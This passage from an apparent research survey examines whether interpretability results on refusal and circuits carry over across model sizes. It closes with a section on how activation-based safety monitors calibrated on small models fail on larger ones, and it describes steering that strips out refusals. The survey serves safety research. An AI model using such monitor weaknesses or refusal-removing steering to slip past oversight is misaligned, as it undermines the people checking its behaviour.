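*Towards Universality* (2024) separates three questions: whether models stay similar when their training differs, when their size differs, and when their architecture differs. It mainly tests architecture, and finds that transformers and Mamba models, which process text without attention, learn many similar features. This result doesn't show whether models of different sizes are also similar.

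### Why study small models?

Computing time is the most obvious reason to leave larger models out of a study. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used a search method that needs the same number of passes through a model whatever its size. They still left out the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, because each pass through a larger model takes longer to compute.

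Access also affects which models researchers study. Studying how a circuit forms requires copies of the model saved during training. Tigges and colleagues chose Pythia because it provides 154 such copies of each model. Researchers also tend to study models that already have tools, and the most detailed tools exist only for small models.

There are three arguments against relying on small models. Larger models may have more redundancy, so removing one component has less effect. Their developers may have trained them differently, as Google did with Gemma-2-27B. And small models lack some abilities altogether, so the mechanisms behind those abilities can't be studied in them.

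### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), the first detailed circuit analysis at this scale, examined an ability of this last kind. It studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. The model has to both work out which answer is correct and give the letter next to it. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent when scored on the letter and on the text of the answer. Guessing would give 25%.

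| Chinchilla model | Letter | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25 | 27 |
| 7B | 26 | 32 |
| 70B | 68 | 65 |

The 7-billion-parameter model could identify some of the correct answers but could not give their letters, so a study of small Chinchilla models would have found no circuit for matching answers to letters.

The standard techniques worked at 70 billion parameters. Direct logit attribution identified 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLP blocks that together supply 80% of the total positive direct effect. Copying the activations of all 45 components from one question into a run on another made the model mostly give the letter that was correct for the first question.

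Patching also identified a head, L24.H18, that collects information from the text of the correct answer and passes it to later heads. Its total effect is therefore much larger than its direct effect. Frank's gate candidate in Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, which suggests that ranking heads by direct effect is risky at any model size.

Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to understand what the components represent. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. They guessed that these heads look for "the Nth item in a list". They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, and found the keys for the four letters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Four points need at least three dimensions to all be the same distance apart.

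If the guess were right, the compressed heads would work with any labels. With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so they seem to use both an item's place in the list and the particular letter that labels it. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The team also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Later parts of the model may reduce confidence in an answer when it is already too high, but the team did not test this.

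Later work has weakened one reason for studying only large models, which is that smaller ones seem to lack some abilities. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that smaller Chinchilla models failed at multiple-choice questions because such questions were rare in their training data, rather than because the task was especially hard. Shao and colleagues have since found circuits for multiple-choice questions in Llama and Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters. An ability that seems to need a large model may therefore only need different training. But the circuits did not transfer well between model sizes, even for this task.

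### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges and colleagues give the best evidence that larger models can use the same algorithm as smaller ones. They tracked the circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

At the end of training, Pythia-160M solves this in three steps. Some heads detect which name occurs twice. Others use that information to direct attention away from the repeated name. A third group copies the remaining name to the output, while other heads lower the repeated name's score.

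To check whether other models do the same, the team measured how much of the effect at each step comes from the expected heads:

share = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating everything that could influence that step

If ablating the expected heads lowers the score by 3 and ablating everything lowers it by 4, their share of the drop is 75%. The shares were generally above 50% in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the last step. There were small differences, such as a type of head for spotting repeated names that the larger models use but that plays no part in Pythia-160M's circuit.

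Individual heads were much less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 copied names for part of training, then stopped after about 30 billion tokens. In another task, the main head for continuing a sequence lost that function late in training, just as a head in the last layer took it over. The model's performance hardly changed. A list of the important heads made at one point in training would therefore have been wrong later, even though the model's size stayed the same.

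The paper also reports that larger models have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and number of components of 0.6, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.9 on the four tasks. Pythia has only six models in this range, so a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and only the 0.9 correlation would. Larger models also have more components in total, so the correlations do not show whether circuits take up a growing share of the model.

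These conditions favoured finding similarity, because all the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, and the tasks are easy enough for most of the small ones. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow more possible algorithms and might give different results. They also did not study fine-tuning, when models learn most of their refusal behaviour.

Tigges and colleagues found that a circuit's components changed less during training in larger models. In later work on Pythia, however, Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches of the largest model agreed on far fewer connections than repeated searches of the smallest. Both findings can be true because two circuits can contain the same heads connected differently. Tigges and colleagues counted components, while Makou and colleagues counted the connections between them.

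### How tools set the range of sizes

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes a lot of computing power and storage, so most researchers use the ones that developers release. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of Gemma-2-9B's training compute to build the first Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 and required storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much.

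The coverage is uneven, as the technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), *Gemma Scope 2*, shows.

| Tool | What it breaks into features | Gemma 3 sizes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place in the model | All five (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B), every layer |
| Transcoder | The computation of one MLP block | All five, every layer |
| Crosscoder | Activations at four layers together | All five, four layers each |
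| Cross-layer transcoder | The MLP computation of the whole model | 270M and 1B only |

The last tool is the most useful for tracing a whole circuit, but its size grows with the square of the number of layers, because features in each layer can write to that layer and every later one. Gemma-3-1B has 26 layers, which gives 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 pairs of layers. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, which gives 1,953 pairs, and its residual stream is more than four times as wide. Circuit analysis of larger models takes a lot of computation even with the single-layer tools. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that built the tools, suggests using smaller sets of features for these models.

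Another way to reach larger models is to use fewer SAEs. The original method for finding circuits made of SAE features had been scaled up to Gemma-2-2B, but it needs three SAEs per layer, so an 80-layer Llama model would need 240. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, puts SAEs at only four points in the residual stream of the 9-billion-parameter model and trains a mask to choose the features that matter. One circuit reproduced 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features.

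This let the researchers study tasks that smaller models fail, such as predicting whether a line of Python code will produce an error. The model decides whether a dictionary contains a key partly by checking whether the word appears twice. When the researchers put the word in the dictionary as a value instead of a key, the model assigned a probability of only about 8% to the correct output, an error message. However, the researchers' shortcut shows only which information the model needs at each of the four points, not which components computed it. For refusal, it could find features for dangerous content without finding a gate head.

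The report also describes how SAE quality can distort comparisons between model sizes. Many studies add back whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct as a single "error" component. A worse SAE leaves more in that component, so the circuit needs fewer features to work. If a larger model's SAEs are worse, its circuits may look simpler for that reason alone.

Refusal research has made little use of this range of tools. Google DeepMind lists refusal among the behaviours Gemma Scope 2 should help explain, but there seems to be no published comparison of refusal across the Gemma 3 sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) shows that such a comparison is practical. It used the tools on models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters and found the same main pattern in all three, though it tested how well feature descriptions hold up across languages and rewordings, not refusal.

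SAE studies of refusal have mostly covered one or two models. For example, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that cause refusal in two open chat models. Single-layer SAEs do exist for larger models. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used them on Gemma-2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and on Llama-3.3-70B.

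Even when an SAE exists for a model, it can be a poor fit for studying refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found that one SAE could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a small number of features. Another SAE, trained on chatbot conversations, needed far fewer features than the first, and its refusal features were easier to interpret. Google DeepMind's newer suite includes SAEs adjusted on chat data, which should help. Tools also lag behind models. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) examined refusal in a small Gemma 4 model and had to train its own SAEs because Google had not released any for it.

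### Reasoning models and commercial models

Nearly all the evidence on refusal comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) instead studied Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, because it runs only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Whether it is a large or small model depends on whether we count total or active parameters, and nobody knows which matters more for refusal.

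The team studied refusals on political topics that are sensitive in China. The model often avoids such questions by giving a government-aligned answer, so the team used a judge model to count these answers as refusals. They computed a steering direction for each layer from the activations just before the model starts to write. Their method gives less weight to directions along which ordinary prompts vary a lot, which the usual difference between averages does not do.

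Steering removed the political refusals, but the model still refused harmful requests. This fits the evidence from smaller models that different kinds of refusal depend partly on different directions. The method also worked on a 4-billion-parameter model. The refusal signal was strongest in deeper layers, as it was in Qwen2.5-72B, and effective control required weak steering at several layers.

García-Ferrero and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was spread over many dimensions. This rules out a signal confined to a few coordinates, but it can be compatible with the finding that one direction controls refusal. In a residual stream with four coordinates, for example, the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is a single direction spread over all four.

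The most detailed study of refusal in a commercial model is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles harmful requests. They found evidence that fine-tuning had built a general feature for harmful requests out of features for specific kinds of harm that the model had learned in pretraining. The search for features upstream of refusal in Gemma-2-2B suggests a similar arrangement, in which many kinds of dangerous content contribute to one direction.

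That similarity is encouraging, but we can't draw conclusions about size from it because Anthropic has not disclosed how large Claude 3.5 Haiku is. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model is now old, and no developer seems to have published a comparable account of refusal inside a flagship model released in 2026. Outsiders can't produce one without the weights.

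### Monitors and audits built on a small model

Suppose a company develops a monitor on a small model and wants to use it on a large one. The monitor measures the activation along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and flags any request that scores above a threshold. In the small model, harmless requests average 2 and harmful ones 10, so the company sets the threshold at 6. In the large model, the averages are 20 and 60. Even if the company translates the direction perfectly, the old threshold would flag almost every request.

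This mistake would be obvious, but a smaller one might not be. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests raises about ten false alarms for each harmful request. If the rate is 3% on the larger model, the monitor raises about thirty, and the people who check the alarms may start to ignore them.

The table lists what a team would need to measure again.

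| Result from the small model | Why it may fail on the target model | What to measure on the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer and strength for a direction | Qwen2.5-72B responded at only one of three depths, and Gemma-2-27B needed less than half the push that Gemma-2-9B did | Effect at several depths and strengths |
| Alarm threshold | Activations differ in length and average | False alarms and missed requests on new prompts |
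| List of important heads | The strongest heads change in influence and depth | Interchange and knockout, then the replies |
| SAE features | Features have no built-in counterparts, and the SAE may not capture refusal | Whether the new SAE rebuilds the refusal direction, and what its features do |
| Automatic refusal counts | Judges miss more refusals in some models than in others | Agreement with human labels |

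Recomputing a refusal direction takes only a few dozen prompts, so there is little reason to rely on one translated from another model. Features and circuits take far more work to find again, so teams will be most tempted to carry them over between models, even though the evidence that they transfer is weakest.

A refusal direction tracks whether the model is about to refuse, so a monitor that uses it may miss harmful requests the model is about to answer, which are the most important ones to catch. The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues extracted from the end of the request is a better candidate. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a team would have to check that harmfulness and refusal are separate in its own model.

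The same checks apply when a model's training changes but its size doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues changed which component of Llama-3.1-8B had the most influence only by changing how they taught it to refuse. Developers should therefore retest their monitors after updating a model's safety training. Storing the weights at lower precision is a smaller worry, since the refusal direction hardly moved when Chhabra and Khalili tried this on two mid-sized models.

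Another problem is that an audit of a small model can only find mechanisms that the small model has. If the larger model can carry out a harmful task that the smaller one can't, the smaller one may never have needed to recognise that kind of request, so a clean result doesn't show how the larger one would handle it. An audit of the larger model has to include prompts that only the larger model can answer.
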